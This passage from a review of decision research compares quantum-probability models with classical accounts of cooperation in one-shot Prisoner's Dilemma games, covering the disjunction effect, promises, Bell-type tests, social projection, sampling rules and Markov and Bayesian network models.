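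Placing ten beliefs so close together also makes the answers unstable. If a player says "six" and the experimenter immediately asks again, the model predicts only a 13% chance that she repeats "six" and a 27% chance that she answers three or lower. Denolf and colleagues defend this by saying that "six" means "somewhere around six". That would explain a change to five or seven, but hardly a change to two.

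Denolf and colleagues also set the model's starting state to match the unasked group's 27.5% cooperation rate, so the model describes the jump after the question but doesn't predict its size.

### Promises to someone else

*TI-games I* (2008), by Busemeyer and the economist Ariane Lambert-Mogiliansky, applies quantum probability to a player's type, or general disposition. "TI" stands for type indeterminacy, the idea that a person has no definite type until she makes a decision. In a single simultaneous game, the theory is equivalent to a standard model in which each player has a fixed type that others don't know. The two can differ if the players first exchange non-binding promises. Making a promise can change a player's type in the quantum model, while in the standard model it need not affect later play.

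Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky tested this with Peter Kvam in 2014. As Busemeyer, Asano and Lu describe the experiment, each round had four stages against computer agents:

1. The player decided whether to promise agent A that she would cooperate in a later game.
2. She played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a different agent, B.
3. She played against A.
4. She played several games against other agents, with no promises.

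Half the agents had a reputation for cooperating and half for defecting. Against agents with a good reputation, players cooperated in 47% of games in the second stage and 40% in the fourth. Against agents with a bad reputation, they cooperated in 16% of games in both stages. The 47% includes players who refused to promise, so it measures the effect of being asked to promise, not only the effect of promising.

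In the model, a player is a superposition of three types: a cooperator, who tends to cooperate; a reciprocator, who does whatever they expect the other player to do; and a defector, who tends to defect. Their amplitudes are *c*, *r* and *d*. Against an agent with a good reputation, the cooperator and reciprocator promise and the defector does not. The player therefore promises with probability *c*² + *r*², and projection then removes the defector, leaving (*c*, *r*, 0) rescaled to length one. If the player refuses, only the defector remains. A rotation with three adjustable angles then turns the player's type into a choice about agent B. In the fourth stage players make no promise, so all three amplitudes go through the rotation together and can interfere. The interference is 40 − 47 = −7 points.

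The model fits well, but Kvam and colleagues estimated its starting states and three angles from the same experiment. Classical explanations are also possible. Psychologists have long argued that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do, so someone who has just promised to cooperate may come to see herself as cooperative. The order of the stages could also matter, because players always faced agent A before the games without promises.

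### Eight models and five findings

Busemeyer, Asano and Lu compared eight quantum models on whether they can reproduce five findings. In the next table, "possible" means that a model has the necessary parts but nobody has applied it to that finding.

| Model | Disjunction effect | Prediction lowers cooperation | Order of questions | Prediction in the sequential game | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
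| Tesař | no | yes | yes | no | possible |
| Yukalov and Sornette | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Pothos and Busemeyer | yes | yes | yes | no | possible |
| Denolf and colleagues | no | possible | no | yes | no |
| Kvam and colleagues | possible | possible | possible | no | yes |
| Asano and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Tanaka and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no |

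No model covers all five findings, even if every "possible" is counted as a "yes". The results on the sequential game and on promises each have one successful model, designed for that experiment.

A model can also get a "yes" without matching the data closely. Pothos and Busemeyer's model gets one for the disjunction effect, although it overstates the Indiana students' cooperation by 9 points or more in both informed conditions. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu say that the ratings are their own judgements and that the table doesn't account for differences in the number of parameters. The table includes no classical models, so it can't show whether one would explain as many findings.

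The models of Pothos and Busemeyer, Asano and colleagues, Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo, and Tanaka and colleagues each have a rule for turning the game's payoffs into choice probabilities. The others need new parameters for each new game. Of the four models with such a rule, only Pothos and Busemeyer's also handles players' predictions, so it alone could forecast how asking for a prediction would affect choices in an untested game.

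### Answers from two players

All the experiments so far have asked each person one question after another. Tull and Ozawa recommend a stricter test that uses answers people give in parallel.

Suppose each of two players gets one of two yes-or-no questions, and we write each answer as +1 or −1. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be one player's answers to her two possible questions, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the other's. If all four answers exist in advance, then

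*A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₂ + *A*₂*B*₁ − *A*₂*B*₂ = *A*₁(*B*₁ + *B*₂) + *A*₂(*B*₁ − *B*₂)

One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the expression equals 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs of players therefore cannot exceed 2, a limit known as a Bell inequality. With an entangled quantum state, the average can reach about 2.83.

In 2021 Waddup and colleagues ran two experiments on a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma that has no Nash equilibrium. They found that people's decisions depended on the context in a way that conflicts with the assumption that answers exist in advance. They also fitted closely matched classical and quantum models, and the quantum model, which uses entanglement, fitted better.

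This comparison is more demanding than most in this literature because the classical model is a serious competitor. But the limit of 2 assumes that neither player's answer depends on the question the other gets. If players know or can guess that question, ordinary reasoning can make their answers depend on it. Physicists rule this out by separating the two measurements so far that no signal can pass between them, but people thinking about each other's choices are not separated in that sense.

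### Predicting, acting and predicting again

Busemeyer, Asano and Lu propose an experiment in which a player predicts the opponent's move, chooses her own, and then predicts again before she learns what the opponent did. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements*, call the general design an ABA experiment because question A comes before and after question B.

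If a model represents answers by projection, a player asked the same question twice in a row must give the same answer both times, because the first answer leaves her in the matching state. Asking a different question in between can change the second answer. In Tesař's model, a player who has predicted cooperation cooperates with probability 0.66, and if she does, she predicts cooperation again with probability 0.66. She defects with probability 0.34, and if she does, she predicts cooperation again with probability 0.34. Her two predictions therefore agree with probability 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55, so the model implies that 45% of players will change their prediction after choosing a move.

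Pothos and Busemeyer's model makes a milder prediction. With the values they fitted in 2009 and the formula that Busemeyer, Asano and Lu use for question order, about 25% of players should change their prediction, whichever move they first predicted.

The rival models use quantum instruments, which specify the probability of each answer and the state after it, which need not be the projected one. Projection models cannot combine two plausible features of human answers, that the order of two questions matters and that people repeat an earlier answer even after answering another question. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues called this an unsolved problem in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*. In 2019 Ozawa and Khrennikov published an instrument model with both features, which predicts that no player will change her prediction.

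The experiment would clearly separate the models, which predict rates of change of 45%, 25% and 0%, but it would not distinguish quantum from classical models. As Tull and Ozawa note, even a simple deterministic classical model can produce both order effects and repeated answers if answering can change the player's state.

Memory also complicates the interpretation. A player may repeat an earlier prediction because she remembers it and wants to be consistent, even if her expectation has changed. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, use quantum instruments to model memory. A classical model can also include memory by keeping a record of the first answer.

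## Classical accounts of cooperation in one-shot games

Many explanations of cooperation in one-shot games from economics and psychology use only ordinary probability. Most of these explain why some people cooperate at all, but it is harder to explain why people cooperate most when they do not know the opponent's move.

### Caring about the other player

Some players may value the opponent's earnings as well as their own. Suppose a player adds *w* times the opponent's payoff to her own. In Pothos and Busemeyer's game, cooperating costs her 5 and gives the opponent 15 more, whatever the opponent does, so she cooperates if *w* is above one third. Knowing the opponent's choice does not change hers, so the theory predicts the same cooperation rate in all three conditions.

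*Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Busemeyer and Pothos, 2012) discusses several other theories of cooperation, including team reasoning, in which a player does what is best for the pair. The pair earns 10 more if she cooperates, whatever the opponent does, so this theory also predicts equal rates of cooperation.

In the theory of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player's better choice can depend on the opponent's move. A player loses *α* for every point by which she earns less than the opponent, and *β* for every point by which she earns more. Defecting against a known cooperator is worth 25 − 20*β* and cooperating is worth 20, so she cooperates if *β* is above one quarter. Against a known defector, defecting is worth 10 and cooperating only 5 − 20*α*, so she always defects. This pattern, called conditional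 cooperation, could explain why Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated in 16% of games with known cooperators but in 3% with known defectors.

It cannot explain the 37% in the unknown condition. If the player expects cooperation with probability *p*, her average gain from cooperating is

*p*(20*β* − 5) − (1 − *p*)(5 + 20*α*)

The second part only lowers the total, so a player with *β* below one quarter never cooperates. Everyone who cooperates in the unknown condition would therefore also cooperate with a known cooperator, and the unknown rate could be at most 16%. The same problem affects any theory that gives each of the four outcomes a fixed value and averages over the opponent's moves, because if cooperating is worse than defecting against each move, it is also worse on average.

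A player's feelings might depend on what she knows as well as on the outcome. For example, she may want to retaliate against an opponent she knows has defected. But retaliation does not explain why people cooperate less with a known cooperator than with an opponent whose move they don't know.

Conditional cooperation is common in sequential games. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, 32 of the 60 people who estimated the others' choices chose to cooperate as second movers if the first mover cooperated. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) models a longer sequence in which each player sees a sample of earlier moves. Its conditional cooperators always cooperate if at least one player in the sample did, and sometimes cooperate even after seeing only defection, to encourage those who move later. The first player expects everyone to copy her, so she always cooperates. In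 a simultaneous game nobody moves later, so cooperating to encourage others makes sense only to a player who acts as if her choice could still influence the opponent's.

*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* uses decision times to separate a player's first inclination from her later deliberation. Its drift diffusion model, a classical model, describes a decision as a noisy walk between two boundaries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The starting point represents the player's initial bias, the average drift how strongly the reasons she considers favor one choice, and the distance between the boundaries her caution.

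The 72 students were equally cautious in all three conditions. Their drift towards defecting was weaker in the unknown condition than in either informed condition. Their starting point was further from cooperation when they knew that the opponent had defected than in the other two conditions. This bias helps to explain the gap in cooperation between the unknown condition and the known-defector condition. The smaller gap between the unknown condition and the known-cooperator condition must come mostly from the drift. These results describe the effect in more detail but do not predict its size, because the researchers estimated each student's drift and bias separately in each condition.

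The proposed reason for the changing bias is that students expect opponents to be like themselves. A student inclined to cooperate expects cooperation, so learning that the opponent defected surprises her and shifts her bias, while learning that the opponent cooperated does not. A general taste for cooperating would not produce such shifts, and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game and the Influence of Personality* found little evidence of such a taste, although it did find links with agreeableness and responsiveness to reward.

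### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone proposed in 2012 that social projection, people's expectation that others will choose as they do, explains cooperation by itself. In their account, people cooperate to the extent that they hold this expectation. A player who reasons this way treats her own choice as evidence about her opponent's, which philosophers call evidential reasoning.

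Let *m* be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the player. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating pays *mR* + (1 − *m*)*S* on average, and defecting pays *mP* + (1 − *m*)*T*. Cooperating therefore pays more if

*m* > 1/(1 + *K*), where *K* = (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*)

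*K* is the cooperation index, which Hristova and Grinberg used to match their payoff tables. It is 0.5 for Pothos and Busemeyer's payoffs and 0.75 for Shafir and Tversky's example game, so the thresholds are two thirds and 57%, respectively.

A player can arrive at a value of *m* by ordinary statistics. Suppose she has no idea how many people cooperate and considers every share *c* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she then finds herself cooperating, she has observed one person's choice, and the probability that the next person also cooperates is

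∫₀¹ *c*² d*c* / ∫₀¹ *c* d*c* = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

If she finds herself defecting, the same calculation gives a probability of 2/3 that the opponent defects. With these probabilities, cooperating in Shafir and Tversky's game is worth 58.3 points on average and defecting 48.3, so she should cooperate. In Pothos and Busemeyer's game, both choices are worth exactly 15.

Like quasi-magical thinking, this reasoning no longer applies once the player knows the opponent's move. Social projection therefore predicts no cooperation in the informed conditions, and cooperation in the unknown condition by everyone whose *m* is above the threshold. This produces a disjunction effect using only ordinary conditional probabilities. By Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle, the player should still defect. Social projection alone does not explain why some informed players cooperate, which requires another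 factor, such as fairness.

Busemeyer and Pothos find the hypothesis convincing. They write that "social projection" describes their coupling term more accurately than "cognitive dissonance" or "wishful thinking", the terms they used in 2009. Both accounts combine the influence of the payoffs with a tendency to expect the opponent to act as the player does. In their view, the accounts differ mainly in purpose. Krueger and colleagues want to explain why cooperating is attractive, while the quantum model is meant to reconcile people's choices with a formal theory of probability. Busemeyer and Pothos also acknowledge that the projection hypothesis predicts behaviour across variations of the game that the quantum model does not yet cover, and say that extending the model would require a better theory of when to read off the choice probabilities.

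They add that payoffs and projection together cannot produce the disjunction effect in a classical model. This is true of their Markov model but not of the expected-value calculation, where the opponent's probability of cooperating depends on which act the player is considering.

The two accounts also make different predictions about what cooperators believe. A player who cooperates because of projection must think that the opponent will probably cooperate too. In the fitted quantum model, only 18% of uninformed players who cooperate expect cooperation. In Tesař's data, 62% of the cooperators who chose before predicting expected cooperation. His payoffs were different, so this does not directly test the fitted values, but the result is much closer to what projection predicts.

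People may also project because it suits them, as Toma and Woltin (2012) argue in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*. In experiments they ran with colleagues, people rated themselves and a partner on a list of traits. They assumed the partner was like them when they expected a joint task to succeed, but not when they expected it to fail. In another study, where success was likely, people projected only if they believed their own traits would be responsible for it. If people project because they want to cooperate, a correlation between projection and cooperation does not show that projection is the cause. These studies measured beliefs about personality, however, not about an opponent's move.

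Toma and Woltin also suggest that the order of people's thoughts matters. People who first consider what their partner will do may judge their similarity to the partner differently from people who first consider what they will do themselves. This would fit Tesař's experiment, in which players cooperated more when they chose before predicting their partner's choice, although the experiment did not measure perceived similarity.

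### Learning from a mixture of games

People might also learn to cooperate from experience, even though defecting brings a larger reward in every game. Chater, Vlaev and Grinberg (2008), in *A New Consequence of Simpson's Paradox*, used a computer simulation and four experiments to study how cooperation can be stable among people who care only about their own rewards. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison comes out one way within every group and the other way when the groups are combined.

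In a hypothetical example, people play two games equally often and cooperate much more in the second, where mutual cooperation has a far higher payoff.

| | Payoffs 5, 10, 20, 25 | Payoffs 5, 10, 60, 65 | Both games combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who cooperate | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Average payoff from cooperating | 8 | 49 | 40.8 |
| Average payoff from defecting | 13 | 54 | 21.2 |

Defecting earns 5 more than cooperating in each game. But most cooperation happens in the second game, where everyone earns more, so cooperating seems to earn almost twice as much overall. A learner who remembers only how well each move has paid, without separating the games, will tend to cooperate.

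This explains cooperation in the unknown condition but not the disjunction effect. If the opponent always cooperates and the learner cooperates at the same rates as in the table, cooperating pays 52 on average and defecting pays 33, so cooperation seems just as attractive as before. To explain the effect, the account would also have to assume that informed players stop relying on past rewards. This is plausible, since informed players in Hristova and Grinberg's study looked mostly at the two payoffs that were still possible. Learning during the experiment is not necessary for the effect, because the students in the 2026 experiment saw their total earnings only at the end.

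Earlier games affect later choices. Vlaev and Chater (2008) report in *Debiasing context effects in strategic decisions* that people's choices move towards the average cooperativeness of the games they have played, because rewards reinforce whichever move they made. They also report that people judge a game by contrast with the games just before it. More than half of the games in Shafir and Tversky's experiment were filler, so their students' cooperation rates may partly reflect those games.

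### Judging two acts from one sample

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, assume that players care only about their own payoffs but think as little as possible. A player treats each move as a gamble on what the opponent will do. She imagines one result from cooperating and one from defecting, then picks the move with the better result, without calculating the average value of each gamble.

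The sample is biased towards pairs in which a lot is at stake. The chance of imagining a pair with probability *p* and utility difference Δ is proportional to

*p* × √(|Δ|(1 + |Δ|))

which is roughly *p* times the size of the difference. The utility of a payoff *x* is *x* to the power 0.85, so each extra point counts for slightly less than the one before. With no information about the opponent, the player gives each move a probability of one half. Shafir and Tversky's example game then works out as follows:

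| Imagined payoff from cooperating | Imagined payoff from defecting | Utility difference | Chance of imagining this pair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 85 | −4.4 | 8% | defect |
| 75 | 30 | 21.2 | 37% | cooperate |
| 25 | 85 | −28.2 | 49% | defect |
| 25 | 30 | −2.6 | 5% | defect |

The player therefore cooperates 37% of the time, as the students did. She cooperates only when she compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, where the opponent's move changes along with hers. If she compared her two payoffs against the same move by the opponent, she would always defect. Her cooperation depends on drawing the two results separately, which Nobandegani and colleagues treat as part of how people choose between gambles.

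The mixed pairs become rarer as the player grows surer of the opponent's move. If she expects cooperation with probability *q*, each mixed pair has probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest at one half and zero when she is certain. The rule gives these cooperation rates:

| Probability that the opponent cooperates | 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0% | 6% | 28% | 37% | 23% | 4% | 0% |

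The rule produces a disjunction effect from ordinary probability, but like social projection it leaves the cooperation of fully informed players unexplained.

If we simplify the rule by using raw payoffs and making each pair's weight proportional to its payoff difference, the four differences add up to 2(*T* − *S*). The cooperation rate at even odds is then (*R* − *P*)/(2(*T* − *S*)), or half the cooperation index. This simplified rule is identical to Asano and Ohya's model when that model has no interference and its rates equal the gains. In that case, a model built with quantum mathematics and a model of lazy but selfish thinking make the same prediction.

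Nobandegani and colleagues tested their rule against experiments that varied the payoffs. In nine games with indices from 0.1 to 0.9, the predicted cooperation rate rose almost linearly with the index (*r* = .9998), as expected if the rate is half the index. In 1965, Rapoport and Chammah had found a linear relationship between the index and people's cooperation. In eleven games by Engel and Zhurakhovska that varied only the payoff for mutual defection, predicted and observed cooperation correlated at .99.

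Two sets of numbers can correlate without being equal. The plot of the eleven games has a scale from 0.2 to 0.7 for people's cooperation rates and from 0 to 0.3 for the predicted rates, so the rule predicted far too little cooperation. The rule cannot predict more than 50% cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because the pair that favours defecting most always has more at stake than the pair that favours cooperating. In Croson's first experiment, however, 77.5% of players cooperated when nobody asked them for a prediction.

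The rule also predicts that players cooperate less as they draw more samples, because their estimates approach the true averages, which favour defecting. Nobandegani and colleagues connect this with Kanazawa and Fontaine's 2013 finding that people who scored higher on an intelligence test cooperated less. The rule may also fit Hristova and Grinberg's results. Their awkward and round payoffs had nearly the same index, so the rule predicts about 36% cooperation with both if players draw one sample. People cooperated less than that, especially with the round numbers. This could have happened because they drew more than one sample, but fewer when the numbers were harder.

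### Networks with hidden variables

A Bayesian network represents a decision as a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest network has an arrow from the opponent's move to the player's. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, point out that this network cannot produce the disjunction effect, whatever its probabilities, because it obeys the law of total probability. They replace the probabilities with amplitudes, so that the paths through the opponent's two possible moves can interfere.

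With even odds on the opponent's move and Shafir and Tversky's informed rates, the network calculates a score for each of the player's moves:

- defecting: 0.905 + 0.903 cos *θ*
- cooperating: 0.095 + 0.069 cos *θ*

The angle *θ* sets the interference. At 90 degrees, the interference is zero and the network is classical. *QuLBIT* (2020) compares the networks with and without interference for this experiment and presents the classical network as a special case.

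To match the observed defection rate of 63%, cos *θ* must be −0.947. The two scores are then 0.050 and 0.029. Because they add up to only 0.08 rather than 1, the network divides each by their sum to get probabilities. This division allows the network to exceed the ceiling on interference that applies to models in which the state rotates. It also makes the result very sensitive to the angle. Changing cos *θ* from −0.90 to −0.97 lowers the predicted defection rate from 74% to 51%.

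Moreira and Wichert calculate *θ* from the similarity between vectors of the network's probabilities instead of fitting it to the unknown rate. They consider this an advantage over models that need the result of an experiment before they can explain it. They also prefer networks because the Hamiltonian in Pothos and Busemeyer's approach grows exponentially with the number of players, while a network breaks a large decision into small parts. This second advantage has no experimental support yet, since Moreira and Wichert found no violations of the sure-thing principle in more complex decisions and tested their network only on small ones.

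Classical networks can also produce the effect if they include a hidden variable, such as a player's type. Wichert and Moreira (2018) examined this possibility in *Are quantum-like Bayesian networks more powerful than classical Bayesian networks?* As Nasu and Maruyama summarise it, hidden variables can match the data, but only with an increasingly complex structure and without a single simple model for both the informed and unknown conditions. That was the reason for preferring the quantum-like version.

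The classical structure can be quite simple, however, if the network has a variable for what the experimenter told the player. Four types are then enough to reproduce all three of Shafir and Tversky's rates:

| Share of players | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | defects | defects | defects |
| 21% | defects | defects | cooperates |
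| 13% | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3% | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

The second type violates the sure-thing principle, and its 21% share is close to the 25% of triads in which students did so. But the table only restates the effect, since it does not explain why anyone would be of the second type. Nasu and Maruyama's own model, which sorts players by how strongly they expect defection, has the same weakness.

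*Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) extends the quantum-like network to include payoffs. It keeps the classical definition of utility but lets interference change the probabilities that weight the payoffs, which can favour cooperating if the angles are suitable. Defecting has the higher payoff against either move, so cooperating can have the higher expected utility only if the weights on the opponent's moves depend on the player's own move. Social projection also makes the weights depend on the player's move, and it gives a psychological reason why they do.

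### A Markov model driven by uncertainty

*A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect* keeps the four pairs of belief and intention, the payoffs and the pull towards agreement, but combines them differently. Informed players can move only between the two pairs that fit what they know, so their beliefs always match what the experimenter told them. Uninformed players can move between any two pairs when they compare payoffs, including directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

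The payoffs move probability from pair *j* to pair *i* at the rate

*x*ᵢ^*λ*/(*x*ᵢ^*λ* + *x*ⱼ^*λ*)

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the player's payoffs in the two pairs and *λ* measures how sharply she distinguishes them. The pull towards agreement moves probability at a rate *d* from pairs in which belief and intention differ to pairs in which they match.

The balance between the two pulls depends on the player's uncertainty, which the model measures by Shannon entropy:

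*E* = −Σ *φ*ᵢ log₂ *φ*ᵢ

Here *φ*ᵢ is the probability of pair *i*. Entropy is 0 for a player who is certain and 2 for one whose probability is spread evenly over all four pairs. The weight on agreement is 2/(1 + exp(−2.5*E*)) − 1, and the remaining weight goes to the payoffs. The model recalculates the entropy and the weights in small steps until the probabilities settle, so the modeller does not have to choose a decision time.

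An uninformed player starts with an entropy of 2 and a weight of 99% on agreement. An informed player starts with an entropy of 1, because she has yet to choose her own move, and a weight of 85%. The payoffs therefore start with about eleven times as much weight for the informed player (15% against 1.3%). This difference largely produces the disjunction effect, much as in Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model, but here the player's uncertainty determines the weights, so the modeller does not set them for each condition. The modeller still chooses the number 2.5, so that the weight on agreement is almost 1 at maximum uncertainty.

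The model has two adjustable parameters, *λ* and *d*. Its creators fitted it and Pothos and Busemeyer's quantum model to several published experiments. In most cases the new model had smaller errors and a better score on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The creators also tried 100 values for each parameter to see what patterns each model could produce. Most settings of the new model gave one of the two patterns that experimenters usually observe, in which the defection rate when the opponent's choice is unknown is either below both of the rates when it is known or between them. A large share of the quantum model's settings gave patterns that they consider unreasonable.

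In 2012, Busemeyer and Pothos argued that quantum models are not simply more flexible than classical ones, since they must obey restrictions that classical models do not. They cited a 2011 Bayesian comparison by Shiffrin and Busemeyer, in which a quantum model did better than a matched classical one after accounting for complexity. The matched model had the same problem as any Markov model that treats the three conditions alike. The new model treats them differently, so its success does not contradict the earlier comparison.

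The same paper is only half right that different payoffs look identical to the player in the quantum model. It draws this conclusion because, in the model's payoff term, switching from cooperating to defecting is always as likely as switching back. With the fitted *μ* of 0.51, a player who is fully set on either move does switch with probability 0.79 by *t* = π/2. But a player who starts evenly split defects with probability 0.90, because the two paths to defecting reinforce each other. The payoffs therefore do affect the choices of undecided players, who are the only kind in the 2009 model. It is still strange that a player determined to defect would usually change her mind.

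### Changing the payoffs

The accounts disagree most clearly about the effect of raising the reward for mutual cooperation while keeping the gain from defecting the same. With payoffs of 5, 10, 20 and 25, defecting earns 5 more than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes. The same is true with payoffs of 5, 10, 60 and 65, but the cooperation index rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The next table shows what each account implies for the unknown condition.

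| Account | Payoffs 5, 10, 20, 25 | Payoffs 5, 10, 60, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Pothos and Busemeyer, fitted values | 43% cooperate | 43% cooperate |
| The same, with *μ* as the gain divided by *T* − *S* | 45% cooperate | 48% cooperate |
| Social projection | cooperate if *m* is above 67% | cooperate if *m* is above 55% |
| One-sample rule | 25% cooperate | 41% cooperate |
| Markov model with entropy, payoffs alone, *λ* = 5 | 25% cooperate | 40% cooperate |

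The basic quantum model predicts no change because its payoff term depends only on the gain from defecting. Dividing the gain by the range of payoffs lowers *μ* from 0.25 to 0.08 in the second game, but with *γ* at 2.09 this raises cooperation by only about 3 points. The value *λ* = 5 in the last row is arbitrary, but any positive *λ* gives a change in the same direction, because 65/60 is smaller than 25/20.

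*Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* also emphasises that cooperation varies with the payoffs, as projection predicts. Fairness theories also predict an increase in cooperation, but mainly among players who know the other's choice. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the minimum *β* for cooperating with a known cooperator falls from one quarter to one twelfth.

The experiments on the cooperation index support the accounts that predict more cooperation as the index rises, but not all of them isolate the effect of the index. Engel and Zhurakhovska raised the payoff for mutual defection, which lowers the index but also increases the gain from defecting against a defector. A modeller could represent that change in the quantum model with a separate *μ* for each belief. In the comparison in the table, the gains are identical and only the index changes.

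Results from different experiments fit the index less well. In the 2026 experiment, mutual cooperation paid an average of 12.4 points more than mutual defection, and the best and worst payoffs differed by an average of 49.4 points, which gives an index of about 0.25. At that index, the one-sample rule predicts about 13% cooperation in the unknown condition, but the students cooperated in 36% of games. Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated in 37%, although the index of their example game was three times as high.

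One way to reconcile these figures is to assume that some people cooperate for other reasons, such as fairness, and that only the rest follow the one-sample rule. In the 2026 experiment, students cooperated in an average of 25% of games when they knew the opponent's move. If 25% of students cooperate anyway, the predicted rate when the move is unknown is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.13, or about 35%. The same calculation for Shafir and Tversky's game gives 43%, 6 percentage points above the observed rate. This model has no fitted parameters, but it uses the observed cooperation rates for known moves, and two experiments are too few to show that it works in general.
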